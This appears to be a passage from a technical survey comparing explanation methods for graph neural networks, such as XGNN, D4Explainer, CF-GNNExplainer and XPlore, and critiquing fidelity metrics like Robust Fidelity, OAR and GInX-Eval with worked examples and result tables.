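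To estimate the influence, OrphicX generates whole graphs from the vectors and runs the GNN on them, sometimes with node features from a different graph. These graphs can contain edges that the input lacks, but OrphicX uses them only to train the explainer. The final explanation is still a mask on the input's edges. Unlike GANExplainer's loss, OrphicX's includes a size penalty, along with a term for matching the GNN's original output.

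Lin and colleagues tested the split by adding random noise to the vectors. At the highest noise level, the GNN's accuracy on molecules fell from 93.5% to 82.6% when they added noise to the three causal numbers, but only to 92.6% when they added it to the other 13. This is good evidence that training concentrated the relevant information in those three numbers. The experiment does not test whether the mask built from them picks out the right edges.

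### What ACGAN-GNNExplainer changes

ACGAN-GNNExplainer gives the generator the GNN's predicted class as well as the graph. Its discriminator has two jobs: to tell generated explanations from real ones and to predict their class. An auxiliary classifier GAN, the "ACGAN" in the name, works this way. The generator's loss becomes

−log D(Exp) − log P(c | Exp) + λ × (1/N) × Σ (f(G) − f(Exp))²,

where P(c | Exp) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the predicted class c. The new middle term rewards explanations that look typical of the class to the discriminator, which may use different evidence from the GNN. Only the squared error involves the GNN itself. Li and colleagues found fidelity unsatisfactory without that term, and they raised λ to 4 for Mutagenicity and 4.5 for NCI1.

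They also measured Fid+ and Fid−. These are the scores with 70% of each molecule's bonds in the explanation:

| Explainer | Mutagenicity: Fid+ | Fid− | NCI1: Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.396 | 0.240 | 0.384 | 0.192 |
| Gem | 0.286 | 0.212 | 0.428 | 0.187 |
| OrphicX | 0.300 | 0.247 | 0.338 | 0.263 |
| ACGAN-GNNExplainer | 0.399 | 0.164 | 0.445 | 0.185 |

ACGAN-GNNExplainer has the best value in every column, though three of the four margins are small. For explanations containing 50 to 90% of the bonds, it led on both scores at every size on NCI1 and at most sizes on Mutagenicity. But on BA-Shapes, OrphicX and GNNExplainer both had a higher Fid+ at every size.

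The added classifier seems to help with molecules. In the 2024 paper, ACGAN-GNNExplainer had higher explanation accuracy than the original GANExplainer at all five sizes on Mutagenicity. On NCI1, it did better at three sizes, worse at one and the same at one. The results on synthetic graphs were mixed.

The smallest of these molecular explanations keeps half the bonds. The best result, a Fid− of 0.025 on NCI1, comes from explanations that keep 90% of them. An explanation that large could preserve the prediction simply because so little is missing.

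### Agreement with the model or with the labels?

Oddly, in the ACGAN-GNNExplainer scores for each dataset, explanation accuracy and Fid− add up to the same number for every explainer and every size, apart from a discrepancy of 0.001 in one NCI1 result. The sum is 0.941 for BA-Shapes, 0.971 for Tree-Cycles and 0.871 for both sets of molecules.

The sums of explanation accuracy and Fid− make sense if both scores use the dataset's labels. Explanation accuracy is then the share of explanations that the GNN classifies correctly, and Fid− is the GNN's accuracy on whole graphs minus that share, so the two add up to the GNN's accuracy. The first two sums match the accuracies of 94.1% and 97.1% that Lin and colleagues report for their GNNs on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. If explanation accuracy instead measured agreement with the GNN's predictions, and Fid− recorded changes in the predicted class,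 each sum would be 1. If Fid− measured changes in probability, as the published formula specifies, there would be no reason for the sum to be constant.

With nine edges on BA-Shapes, for example, ACGAN-GNNExplainer has an explanation accuracy of 1.000 and a Fid− of −0.059. The negative Fid− suggests that some explanations led the GNN to the correct label when the whole graph had not. A faithful explanation should reproduce the GNN's mistakes, but explanation accuracy rises when explanations correct them. On the molecules, an explainer that reproduced every prediction would score 0.871, and an explainer could score higher only by correcting wrong predictions.

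The original GANExplainer results probably have the same problem, because GNNExplainer's BA-Shapes scores are identical in the two papers at four of the five sizes. The perfect Tree-Cycles scores may therefore include a node whose prediction the explanation changed.

The Fid+ results are also less impressive under the label-based reading. On Mutagenicity, removing ACGAN-GNNExplainer's explanation lowers accuracy from 87% to about 48%, whether the explanation contains half the bonds or 90% of them. That is close to guessing between two classes. Once the remaining fragment is too damaged for the GNN to classify, Fid+ can no longer show which bonds mattered.

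Scores for the same explainer also vary widely between papers. The table gives explanation accuracy in percent.

| Explainer and test | Lin and colleagues (2021) | Lin and colleagues (2022) | Li and colleagues, GANExplainer | Li and colleagues, ACGAN-GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem, BA-Shapes, 5 edges | 93.4 | 64.7 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Gem, Tree-Cycles, 7 edges | 87.5 | 88.6 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
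| OrphicX, BA-Shapes, 5 edges | – | 82.4 | – | 73.5 |
| OrphicX, Mutagenicity, half the bonds | – | 71.4 | – | 45.4 |

Some variation in scores is expected because each group trains its own GNN and explainer. But OrphicX's two Mutagenicity scores differ by 26 percentage points, far more than ACGAN-GNNExplainer's lead over the next-best explainer on any of the molecular tests.

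## D4Explainer and XGNN: explanations with edges the input lacks

GANExplainer's generator can propose any edge, but the method deletes those that the input lacks. XGNN and D4Explainer deliberately allow such edges. XGNN builds a small graph from scratch to show what a GNN associates with a class. D4Explainer can do this too, and it can also add bonds to a molecule to show what would change the molecule's classification. Neither result shows which part of an input produced a prediction, and much of the disagreement over whether an explanation must be a subgraph of the input comes from confusing these three questions.

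### The case for dropping the subgraph requirement

A subgraph explanation covers one prediction. Someone who wants to know what a GNN has learned about mutagenic molecules in general would have to read many such explanations and find what they have in common. *Prototype-Based Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) therefore distinguishes instance-level explanations, which concern one input, from model-level explanations, which describe the model's general behaviour and so are not defined as subgraphs of a particular input.

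Subgraph explanations also work poorly when a prediction depends on something missing from the graph. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan model that approves applicants with an income above 5 and more than three connections. The model rejects Alice, who has an income of 6 and three connections, because she lacks a fourth.

The most serious objection is distribution shift. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *D4Explainer*, argue that explainers limited to the input's edges often change a model's output only by giving it unfamiliar graphs. For example, if a model distinguishes trees from cycles, an explainer can delete edges from a tree until the model classifies the remaining fragment as a cycle. Deleting edges from a tree can never create a cycle, so the output changes only because the fragment is unfamiliar. Adding an edge that closes a cycle would change the output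 for a reason a person can recognize.

This is a good argument against trusting the model's output on fragments. It doesn't show that an explanation should contain edges the input lacks, because an explainer could test a real subgraph inside a graph more like the training data and still return only the subgraph.

### XGNN: building a graph for a class

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, look for the graph that a trained GNN assigns to a chosen class c with the highest probability:

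G* = argmax_G P(f(G) = c).

Gradient descent can't add or remove whole edges, so XGNN trains a generator by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its choices. For molecules, it works like this:

1. The generator starts with a single atom, usually carbon.
2. It chooses an atom in the current graph, then a second atom to connect to it. The second atom can already be in the graph or can be a new one from a list of elements.
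3. The GNN scores the enlarged graph. XGNN also completes the graph ten times and averages the scores of the finished versions, because a good first step may not look good yet.
4. If the total reward is negative, XGNN undoes the step. In either case, it updates the generator to favour choices with higher rewards.

With ℓ classes, the reward for a step is

R = [p(G′) − 1/ℓ] + λ₁ × [average p(finished graph) − 1/ℓ] + λ₂ × R_rules,

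where G′ is the enlarged graph and p is the GNN's probability for class c. Subtracting 1/ℓ makes the reward positive only when the GNN does better than an even split between the classes. Suppose there are two classes and λ₁ is 1. If the enlarged graph gets 0.7 and the finished versions average 0.9, the first two terms add up to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. R_rules penalizes forbidden steps, such as giving an atom more bonds than its valency allows.

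Yuan and colleagues first tested XGNN on a GNN that separates graphs with cycles from graphs without them. Every graph that XGNN generated for the "cyclic" class contained a cycle, and none of those for the "acyclic" class did. On MUTAG, the graphs for "mutagenic" often contained carbon rings and NO2 groups. Chlorine was common in the graphs for "non-mutagenic", but XGNN could also produce graphs with chlorine that the GNN classified as mutagenic. Someone who saw only the "non-mutagenic" graphs might have concluded that the GNN treats chlorine as a sign that a molecule is non-mutagenic.

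These results are selected examples, and there is no competing method to compare them against. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the molecules may not be real compounds, since valency is the only chemical rule they enforce. In a survey later in 2020, Yuan and colleagues add that XGNN had been shown to work only for whole-graph classification.

Another limitation of the objective is that the graph with the highest probability need not be typical of the class. In the worked example, the model adds up the features of a node's neighbours. One neighbour with feature 2 gives a probability of 0.881, two give 0.982 and three give 0.998. A generator that maximizes this probability would add as many such neighbours as its size limit allows, even if no node in the data has more than one. The resulting graph correctly shows what the model responds to, but it could mislead someone who assumes it is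 typical of the data.

### D4Explainer: adding noise and removing it

D4Explainer uses a diffusion model trained on the dataset to keep its graphs realistic. The model learns to reconstruct data that random noise has damaged. The noise flips entries of the adjacency matrix, so it adds edges as well as removing them. A molecule with 25 atoms has 300 pairs of atoms, of which perhaps 25 share a bond. If each entry has a 10% chance of flipping, the noise removes about 2.5 bonds and adds about 27.5. At the highest noise level, every pair has an even chance of being connected, so none of the molecule's structure remains.

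A neural network then receives the noisy graph, the original node features and the noise level. It predicts a probability for every possible edge, and D4Explainer samples a graph from those probabilities. Training minimizes

L = L_dist + α × L_cf.

L_dist is the cross-entropy between the predicted edges and those of the original graph, so it is lower when the reconstruction is more accurate. L_cf is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the GNN assigns to the class it originally predicted, so L_cf falls as p falls. In the worked example, lowering p from 0.881 to 0.269 would reduce L_cf from 2.127 to 0.313. The setting α controls the trade-off between staying close to the input and changing the prediction.

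L_dist weights each noise level by 1 − 2β + 1/T, where β is the chance that an entry has flipped and T is the number of noise steps. Since β rises from 0 to 0.5 as noise increases, the published formula gives the noisier cases the least weight, although Chen and colleagues say it favours these harder cases.

To explain a class, D4Explainer trains the network with L_dist alone and starts from a random graph. At each step, the network produces several cleaned-up graphs, typically 20 or more, and D4Explainer keeps the one to which the GNN assigns the highest probability for the class. It then adds slightly less noise to that graph than before and repeats. On Mutag, its six-node graphs had an average class probability of 0.832, compared with 0.523 for XGNN's, which were also nearly twice as dense. With seven nodes, the averages were closer, at 0.856 for D4Explainer and 0.824 for XGNN.

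For single predictions, Chen and colleagues measured how often each explainer changed the GNN's output as the limit on edits rose from zero to 30% of the number of edges. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | CF-GNNExplainer | D4Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycle | 0.652 | 0.812 | 0.917 |
| BA-3Motif | 0.250 | 0.302 | 0.912 |
| Mutag | 0.450 | 0.797 | 0.765 |
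| BBBP | 0.212 | 0.623 | 0.781 |
| NCI1 | 0.375 | 0.715 | 0.737 |

D4Explainer came first on seven of eight datasets and lost to CF-GNNExplainer on Mutag. It likely had some advantage, because the baselines could only delete edges and most of them were not designed to change predictions.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the edited molecules resembled the test molecules in their number of bonds per atom, their clustering and their spectrum (a numerical summary of overall structure). D4Explainer's were the closest on BBBP and NCI1 and second closest on Mutag. None of these statistics depends on which kinds of atom the bonds connect, so a molecule can match them and still be chemically impossible.

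### Counterfactuals by deletion

*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve et al., 2021) deletes edges to find counterfactual explanations, which are small changes that would alter the prediction. Its mask works like GNNExplainer's, except that each entry is zero or one. The loss pushes the GNN away from its original class and penalizes each deletion, and the method returns the smallest set of deletions it finds that changes the prediction.

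CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for 79% of nodes on Tree-Cycles, 93% on Tree-Grid and 61% on BA-Shapes, deleting between 1.5 and 2.4 edges on average. For nodes in a planted motif, at least 94% of the explanations deleted only edges inside the motif. Deleting GNNExplainer's six highest-ranked edges on Tree-Cycles changed only 45% of predictions. Lucic and colleagues regard finding a subgraph that preserves a prediction and finding a change that overturns it as "fundamentally different problems", so they don't count this as a failure of GNNExplainer.

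The edges that CF-GNNExplainer deletes were all in the input, so they form a subgraph of it. They also pass the label version of the removal test by construction. A counterfactual breaks the subgraph requirement only if it adds edges or changes features.

### When deletion cannot change the answer

Zhang and colleagues argue that deletion sometimes cannot change a prediction when addition can. They use a simplified model in which a node keeps its class as long as its score is above zero. The score is a fixed bias plus a contribution from each neighbour, and every existing neighbour's contribution is positive.

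Suppose the bias is −0.5 and three neighbours contribute 1.5, 1 and 1, for a score of 3. Other nodes would each contribute −2 if they were connected.

| Change | Score | Does the class change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| Delete the strongest neighbour | 1.5 | No |
| Delete the two strongest | 0.5 | No |
| Delete all three | −0.5 | Yes |
| Add one opposing neighbour | 1 | No |
| Add two opposing neighbours | −1 | Yes |

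Adding two edges can change the prediction here, but deleting two cannot. If the score is m and each addition lowers it by at least γ, then m/γ additions, rounded up, are enough. Deletion fails if the bias plus the weakest neighbour's contribution is above zero and at least one neighbour remains. Deleting all three edges works in this example because the bias is negative. With a bias of 0.5, no set of deletions would work.

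The result depends on the simplifications. Many GNNs divide messages by the number of neighbours, so deleting one edge changes the influence of the others. Existing edges can also oppose the prediction, as v–c does in the worked example. Suitable opposing nodes may not exist.

Zhang and colleagues support the argument with tests on Cora, the network of research papers. CF-GNNExplainer found no deletion-only counterfactual for 226 of 280 correctly classified nodes (81%) or for 144 of 220 misclassified ones (65%). But its failure to find a counterfactual does not prove that none exists. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, the same explainer changed 49% of predictions on Cora, about twice the success rate implied by those failures. In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026) report that it succeeded for every Cora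 node they tested. These studies trained different GNNs or chose different settings, so the 81% figure is weak evidence of how often deleting edges cannot change a prediction.

Restricting a single method gives a better estimate. ATEX-CF can make both kinds of edit. It takes candidate deletions from the node's neighbourhood and candidate additions from GOttack, a program designed to fool GNNs. It gives each candidate a value between −1 and 1, where above 0.5 means "add" and below −0.5 means "delete". Its loss penalizes the number of edits and large changes to local structure, and a final step removes unnecessary edits.

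With up to five edits, ATEX-CF changed 69% of predictions on Cora. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only deletions, by making a single addition exceed the whole budget, it changed 43%. Additions therefore helped with roughly a quarter of the nodes, a substantial gain but much smaller than one would expect from the failure rates.

The added edges also have to be possible. Alice could make a new connection, but a published paper cannot easily add a citation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their structural checks would not rule out an explanation in which a paper cites one written after it.

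### XPlore: making missing edges adjustable

XPlore, from March 2026, changes the mask. In *Beyond Edge Deletion*, De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) point out that when a mask P multiplies the adjacency matrix A, the gradient for each entry of P is also multiplied by the matching entry of A. For a missing edge, the entry of A is zero, so gradient descent never adjusts the mask entry. The same multiplication guarantees that GNNExplainer and GANExplainer return a real subgraph and prevents CF-GNNExplainer from adding an edge.

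XPlore stores the input's edges in an adjustable matrix and multiplies that by a matrix of ones, so gradients reach every pair of nodes. It can also switch node features off or scale them up or down, which lets it explain predictions that no edge change would alter.

Taken literally, the published procedure would start with about half of the missing edges present. Each missing edge's value begins at zero plus a little random noise, and an edge counts as present if the logistic function of its value is at least 0.5. Since σ(0) is exactly 0.5, positive noise is enough to make an edge present. An optional matrix of offsets could prevent this by lowering the starting values.

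De Sanctis and colleagues tested their method on 18 benchmarks and report gains of up to 56.3% in the share of predictions changed. They say the method reduces the problem of unfamiliar graphs but does not fully solve it, and that its edited molecules may break chemical rules.

### A comparison without a winner

In September 2026, Villia and colleagues tested six counterfactual explainers on eleven datasets, but did not include ATEX-CF or XPlore. The table shows their results for BBBP, where an average molecule has about 25 bonds. CF² only deletes edges. GCFExplainer looks for changes that work across many molecules, while RSGG-CE and GIST transform one molecule at a time. The last row gives the results of a brute-force search through combinations of up to two deletions and two additions.

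| Explainer | Predictions changed | Average edits | Fall in probability | Minimality | Seconds per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 22% | 2.05 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.55 |
| D4Explainer | 90% | 10.49 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 6.86 |
| RSGG-CE | 34% | 4.67 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| GIST | 38% | 27.95 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 16.82 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 11.38 |
| Brute-force search | 65% | 1.57 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 43.36 |

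Minimality is the share of smaller subsets of the edits that don't change the prediction, so a high value means few unnecessary edits. Excluding the brute-force search, a different explainer is best in each of the five columns. GIST edits more bonds than an average molecule has, so its output is closer to a replacement molecule than an explanation of the original.

D4Explainer's 10.49 edits are also far from the small change a counterfactual should be. The problem is clearer on BA-2Motifs, where the two motifs, a house and a five-node cycle, differ by one edge. The brute-force search changed every prediction with one edit, whereas D4Explainer averaged 36.72 edits on graphs with about 25 edges. Only 44% of its edits touched the motif. In the original D4Explainer experiments, the 30% limit on edits hid this tendency.

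On single-node predictions, the ability to add edges did not guarantee that an explainer could change the prediction. CF-GNNExplainer, which only deletes edges, changed every prediction on BA-Shapes with about one edit each, while D4Explainer changed 53% with about 35 edits each. On Tree-Cycles, D4Explainer changed every prediction and CF-GNNExplainer changed only 39%.

### What an added edge can explain

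In the worked example, adding an edge from v to a non-neighbour with feature −3 lowers the sum from 2 to −1 and the probability from 0.881 to 0.269. That edge is a correct answer to what would change the prediction, but it cannot be part of an explanation of which part of the input produced 0.881, because it carried no message in the original input. Adding an edge to any other non-neighbour with a feature below −2 would also have changed the class, so the choice of this edge gives no information about v's existing neighbourhood.

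This settles some of the dispute. Li, Zhou and colleagues are right that XGNN's graphs may not occur in the input, but that is a defect only if such a graph is presented as the reason for a single molecule's classification, not if it describes a class. Chen and colleagues are right that a search for counterfactuals should consider edges the input lacks, but that doesn't mean GNNExplainer or SubgraphX should return them.

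A method can also combine the two kinds of explanation. DR-CFGNN (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026, *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*) first explains the prediction by running SubgraphX to find the part of the input that supports it. It then shows how to change the prediction by deleting edges from that part and using a network trained to predict missing edges to build a pattern typical of another class.

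Alice's rejection is harder to classify. One could argue that the zeros in the adjacency matrix, one for each connection she lacks, are part of the input and caused the rejection, although no particular missing edge is responsible. In a network of 1,000 people she lacks 996 connections, and under the stated rule any one of them would have secured the loan. The factual explanation is that she has only three connections, and giving it requires showing her whole neighbourhood. The advice to add a fourth is a separate and probably more useful answer.

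An edge can also be missing because the data is incomplete. Villia and colleagues imagine a GNN that predicts drugs A and B are safe together, but would predict a reaction if A also interacted with a third drug, C. If nobody has tested A with C, a doctor can see from the added edge what to investigate.

It remains unclear when an added edge reveals a model's reasoning and when it only exploits a weakness. Lucic and colleagues distinguish counterfactuals from attacks partly by intent, but the same edge could serve either purpose. Zhang and colleagues argue that successful attacks tend to resemble explanations. On Cora, they compared vector representations of the edges changed by GOttack and of GNNExplainer's output, and the average similarity was 0.80 for successful attacks and 0.39 for failed ones. However, they ran GNNExplainer on the attacked graph. A successful attack adds edges that determine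 the new prediction, so GNNExplainer should find them whether or not they reveal anything about the original prediction.

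## Robust Fidelity: testing subgraphs unlike the training graphs

Distribution shift, which D4Explainer was designed to reduce, also makes Fid+ and Fid− hard to interpret. An NO2 group has two bonds, while an average molecule in Mutagenicity has about 31. If a GNN's prediction changes when it receives only those two bonds, Fid− is the same whether the explanation left out evidence or the GNN just handles tiny graphs badly.

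Researchers have tried to separate the two causes by damaging less of the graph, training the model on damaged graphs, or surrounding the explanation with other material. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) notes that researchers often still neglect the problem when they evaluate GNN explanations.

### How unfamiliar are the fragments?

In *MixupExplainer*, Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023) compared the vector a GNN computes for a whole graph with the vector it computes for the planted motif alone. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was 0.579 on BA-2Motifs, 0.775 on MUTAG and 0.962 on Tree-Cycles, so the shift is severe on BA-2Motifs but slight on Tree-Cycles.

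Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, found that testing a GNN on subgraphs unlike its training graphs affects its predictions. On a synthetic dataset whose graphs contain either a house or a grid motif, they deleted the irrelevant edges first. The GNN's accuracy fell even though the motifs were still there.

Testing a subgraph unlike the training graphs can also make a bad explanation look good. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a molecule that is mutagenic because of its NH2 group. An explainer wrongly returns a carbon–chlorine bond, but the GNN classifies that fragment as mutagenic, so the explanation passes the keep-only test.

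### A definition based on typical graphs

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, start from a definition that never runs the model on a fragment. An explanation function is good if it satisfies two conditions:

I(Ŷ; G | S is in G) ≤ ζ

average number of edges in S ≤ s.

Ŷ is the model's prediction, I is mutual information, and ζ and s are small numbers. The first condition means that once we know a graph contains S, the rest of the graph adds almost no information about the prediction. Suppose a model gives every molecule a definite label. The rest of the graph adds zero bits if the model labels all molecules with an NO2 group mutagenic, and 0.47 bits if it labels only 90% of them mutagenic.

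This calculation weights each molecule by how often it occurs in the data, so the model's behaviour on a lone NO2 group is irrelevant. But nobody can do the calculation for realistic graphs, because there are too many possible graphs. Fid+ and Fid− are used instead, and Zheng and colleagues argue that these substitutes can contradict it.

Their counterexample uses large random graphs, some of which also contain a cycle through every node. With 100 nodes and an edge probability of 0.5, a graph has about 2,500 edges, and the cycle has 100. The model predicts class 1 if the graph contains the cycle and has at least 1,250 edges. The edge minimum almost never changes the prediction on real inputs, so the cycle is an almost perfect explanation under the definition.

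Suppose 60% of the graphs contain the cycle. Removing the cycle changes the prediction for every one of these graphs, so Fid+ is 0.6. Keeping only the cycle leaves 100 edges, which is too few and changes the same predictions, so Fid− is also 0.6. The combined score, Fid+ − Fid−, is zero.

A random half of the edges almost never contains the whole cycle, and neither does the other half, so both tests again give 0.6 and the random explanation ties with the cycle. This is a problem, since the cycle is a nearly perfect explanation. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a random set of more than 1,250 edges would score 0.2 and beat the cycle, but that appears to be a mistake. An explanation that keeps everything except one random edge does beat the cycle, with a combined score of about 0.58.

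The size rule is part of the model, so a complete account of the model's behaviour should include it. But someone asking why the model put a particular 2,500-edge graph in class 1 rarely wants to know what it does with a 100-edge graph.

### Deleting a random share of the edges

Robust Fidelity makes smaller changes to the graph. In the removal test, it deletes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁. In the keep-only test, it keeps the whole explanation and also keeps each edge of the complement with probability α₂. If S′ is the random set of deleted explanation edges and C′ is the random set of retained complement edges, the scores are

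robust Fid+ = p(G) − average of p(G \ S′)

robust Fid− = p(G) − average of p(S ∪ C′).

Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the ordinary fidelity scores. Setting α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 leaves the graph unchanged, so there is no distribution shift, but every explanation scores zero. Zheng and colleagues use α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9, and average over 50 random draws.

Suppose a molecule has 20 bonds, two of them in an NO2 group. A model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.9 if the graph contains both NO2 bonds and has at least 12 bonds in total, and 0.1 otherwise. The 12-bond rule represents the model's unfamiliarity with small graphs. One explainer returns the NO2 group, and another returns nine irrelevant carbon bonds.

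| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid+ | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO2 group (2 bonds) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.152 | 0.000 |
| Carbon bonds (9 bonds) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.152 |

The ordinary tests do not distinguish between the carbon bonds and the NO2 group as explanations. Deleting the nine carbon bonds leaves only 11 bonds, so the probability falls because the remaining graph is unlike the training graphs. Robust Fid+ instead deletes each bond in the explanation with a 10% chance. This removes about one of the nine carbon bonds, which does not change the model's prediction. The NO2 group has a 19% chance of losing at least one of its two bonds, which lowers the probability by 0.8, so the average fall is 0.152.

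Robust scores are small because most draws change little, so they are comparable only between tests with the same α₁ and α₂. They also handle redundancy poorly. If the molecule had two NO2 groups and either one were enough for the prediction, an explanation containing both would have an ordinary Fid+ of 0.8. Its robust Fid+ would be only 0.029, because a draw would have to damage both groups to affect the prediction.

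### Does it rank explanations correctly?

Zheng and colleagues tested the scores on explanations whose order of quality they knew. They took the planted motif or chemical group as the correct answer, then deleted between 0 and 90% of its edges and added between 0 and 90% of the other edges. For each share of added edges, they checked whether a score put the six levels of deletion in the correct order. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between each score and the number of edge errors. The correlation would be −1 for a perfect Fid+ and 1 for a perfect Fid−. GCN, like GIN, is a standard GNN architecture.

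| Model and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
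| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The robust scores are almost perfect in seven of the eight rows, while the ordinary ones often have the wrong sign. In one MUTAG example, an explanation with no useful information beat the correct one on both ordinary tests. Its Fid− was −0.030, compared with the correct one's 0.627. The correct explanation did better on the robust tests.

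On Tree-Grid with GIN, every score ranks the explanations in the reverse of the expected order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalizes poorly on this task, but their GIN model classified 97% of the test nodes correctly. Like motif-recovery scores, the expected order assumes that the model relies on the whole grid, and it is wrong if the model doesn't.

Zheng and colleagues justify treating the planted patterns as correct by the models' accuracy. They also prove that what explains an accurate model nearly explains the true labels, within a margin that depends on the error rate. In a two-class problem, where the maximum is 1 bit, the margin is 0.08 bits at an error rate of 1%. It is about 0.70 bits at 19%, the test error of their GCN on MUTAG, so the theorem guarantees little for that model.

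The choice of α₁ also matters, since on Tree-Cycles the correlation for robust Fid+ had the wrong sign when α₁ was above 0.2. Without known correct explanations, a user would have no direct way to notice this. With 50 draws, the evaluation took 4 to 17 times as long. For the GCN on MUTAG, it took 302 seconds instead of 57. Returning the whole graph still gives a perfect result on the keep-only test, as it does with the ordinary scores.

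### OAR: changing everything except the explanation

Fang and colleagues' method, OAR, also leaves the model unchanged. It holds the explanation fixed and randomly adds and deletes edges elsewhere in the graph. If the explanation contains what the prediction depends on, these changes should hardly affect the prediction. The basic score is the average of p(G′) − p(G) over the altered graphs G′, and it is close to zero for a good explanation.

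Some altered graphs will make no chemical sense, so OAR gives them less weight. It bases each graph's weight on how well an autoencoder trained on the dataset can reconstruct it. Suppose three altered graphs have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.79, compared with 0.63 if all three counted equally.

SimOAR, a simpler version of OAR, limits the number of changed edges instead of using an autoencoder. Training the autoencoder took 93.7% of OAR's running time on a set of 70,000 digit graphs.

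Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers by how much of the known pattern each one recovered. They then counted how many of the 15 possible pairs of explainers each test put in the same order as this ranking. Guessing would order 7.5 pairs correctly on average. DSE is an earlier method that uses a generative model to fill in the graph around the explanation. BA3 and TR3 are synthetic datasets.

| Test | BA3 | TR3 | Digit graphs | Mutagenicity |
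|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-only | 11 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| DSE | 11 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| OAR | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| SimOAR | 14 | 13 | 14 | 12 |

OAR's advantage is large on the digit graphs, where both older tests did worse than guessing. The comparison again treats pattern recovery as the truth, and it covers only six explainers. OAR measures only sufficiency, so an explanation that includes the whole graph would score perfectly because it leaves nothing to change.

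OAR took 1.78 milliseconds per graph on Mutagenicity, SimOAR took 0.96, and the keep-only test took 0.13. Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR for most purposes, partly because OAR's autoencoder is itself a black box.

### F-Fidelity: preparing the model for missing parts

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) object to their earlier method because a model may be unreliable even when only a few edges are missing. They also point out that a fixed share of a large explanation can still be a large part of the input.

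F-Fidelity therefore fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β of the whole. During the test, it never deletes more than that. With an input of m elements and an explanation of s elements, the removal test deletes

min(α₁ × s, β × m)

elements. In a graph with 100 edges and β = 0.1, an explanation of 60 edges with α₁ = 0.5 would lose 10 edges instead of 30. The random deletions do not depend on any explainer, so one fine-tuned model can be used to compare all of them.

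The main experiments used images, time series and text instead of graphs. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to good explanations and checked whether each test ranked the noisier ones lower. In the hardest image experiment, a perfect removal test would have a correlation of −1. Ordinary Fid+ had 0.81, Robust Fidelity 0.20 and F-Fidelity −0.60. In several other experiments, Robust Fidelity already had a perfect correlation, so fine-tuning could not improve the result.

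F-Fidelity may also help users choose the size of an explanation, which PGExplainer users have to guess. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the explainer ranks elements correctly and the important ones form a distinct group, the removal score rises with the explanation size s until the explanation contains the whole group. The score falls once s is large enough, so its peak suggests the right size.

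The drawback is that the scores describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original. Training with random deletions makes the model better at handling missing evidence, perhaps by using information that the original ignored. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that adapting only the classifier, a smaller change, also reduced the effect of distribution shift on its fidelity scores.

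### GInX-Eval: retraining after each deletion

GInX-Eval trains the model on the damaged graphs that the explainer produces:

1. It ranks the explanatory edges in every training and test graph.
2. It deletes the top 10% from all the graphs, fine-tunes the original model on the reduced training graphs and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
3. It repeats this for larger shares, up to 90% in the experiments.

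The score GInX(t) is one minus the test accuracy after deleting a share t. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers whose top-ranked edges matter most:

EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) × [GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)], for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8.

A 0.4 drop in accuracy adds 0.4 to EdgeRank if it happens as the first 10% of edges are removed, but only 0.08 if it happens between 80% and 90% removal.

On the house-and-grid graphs, fine-tuning solved the problem that Amara and colleagues had found. Accuracy stayed level when they deleted irrelevant edges first and fell sharply when they deleted the motif first. They then compared twelve explainers on six datasets and concluded that several, including PGExplainer and Integrated Gradients, were no better than random. GNNExplainer was among the better ones.

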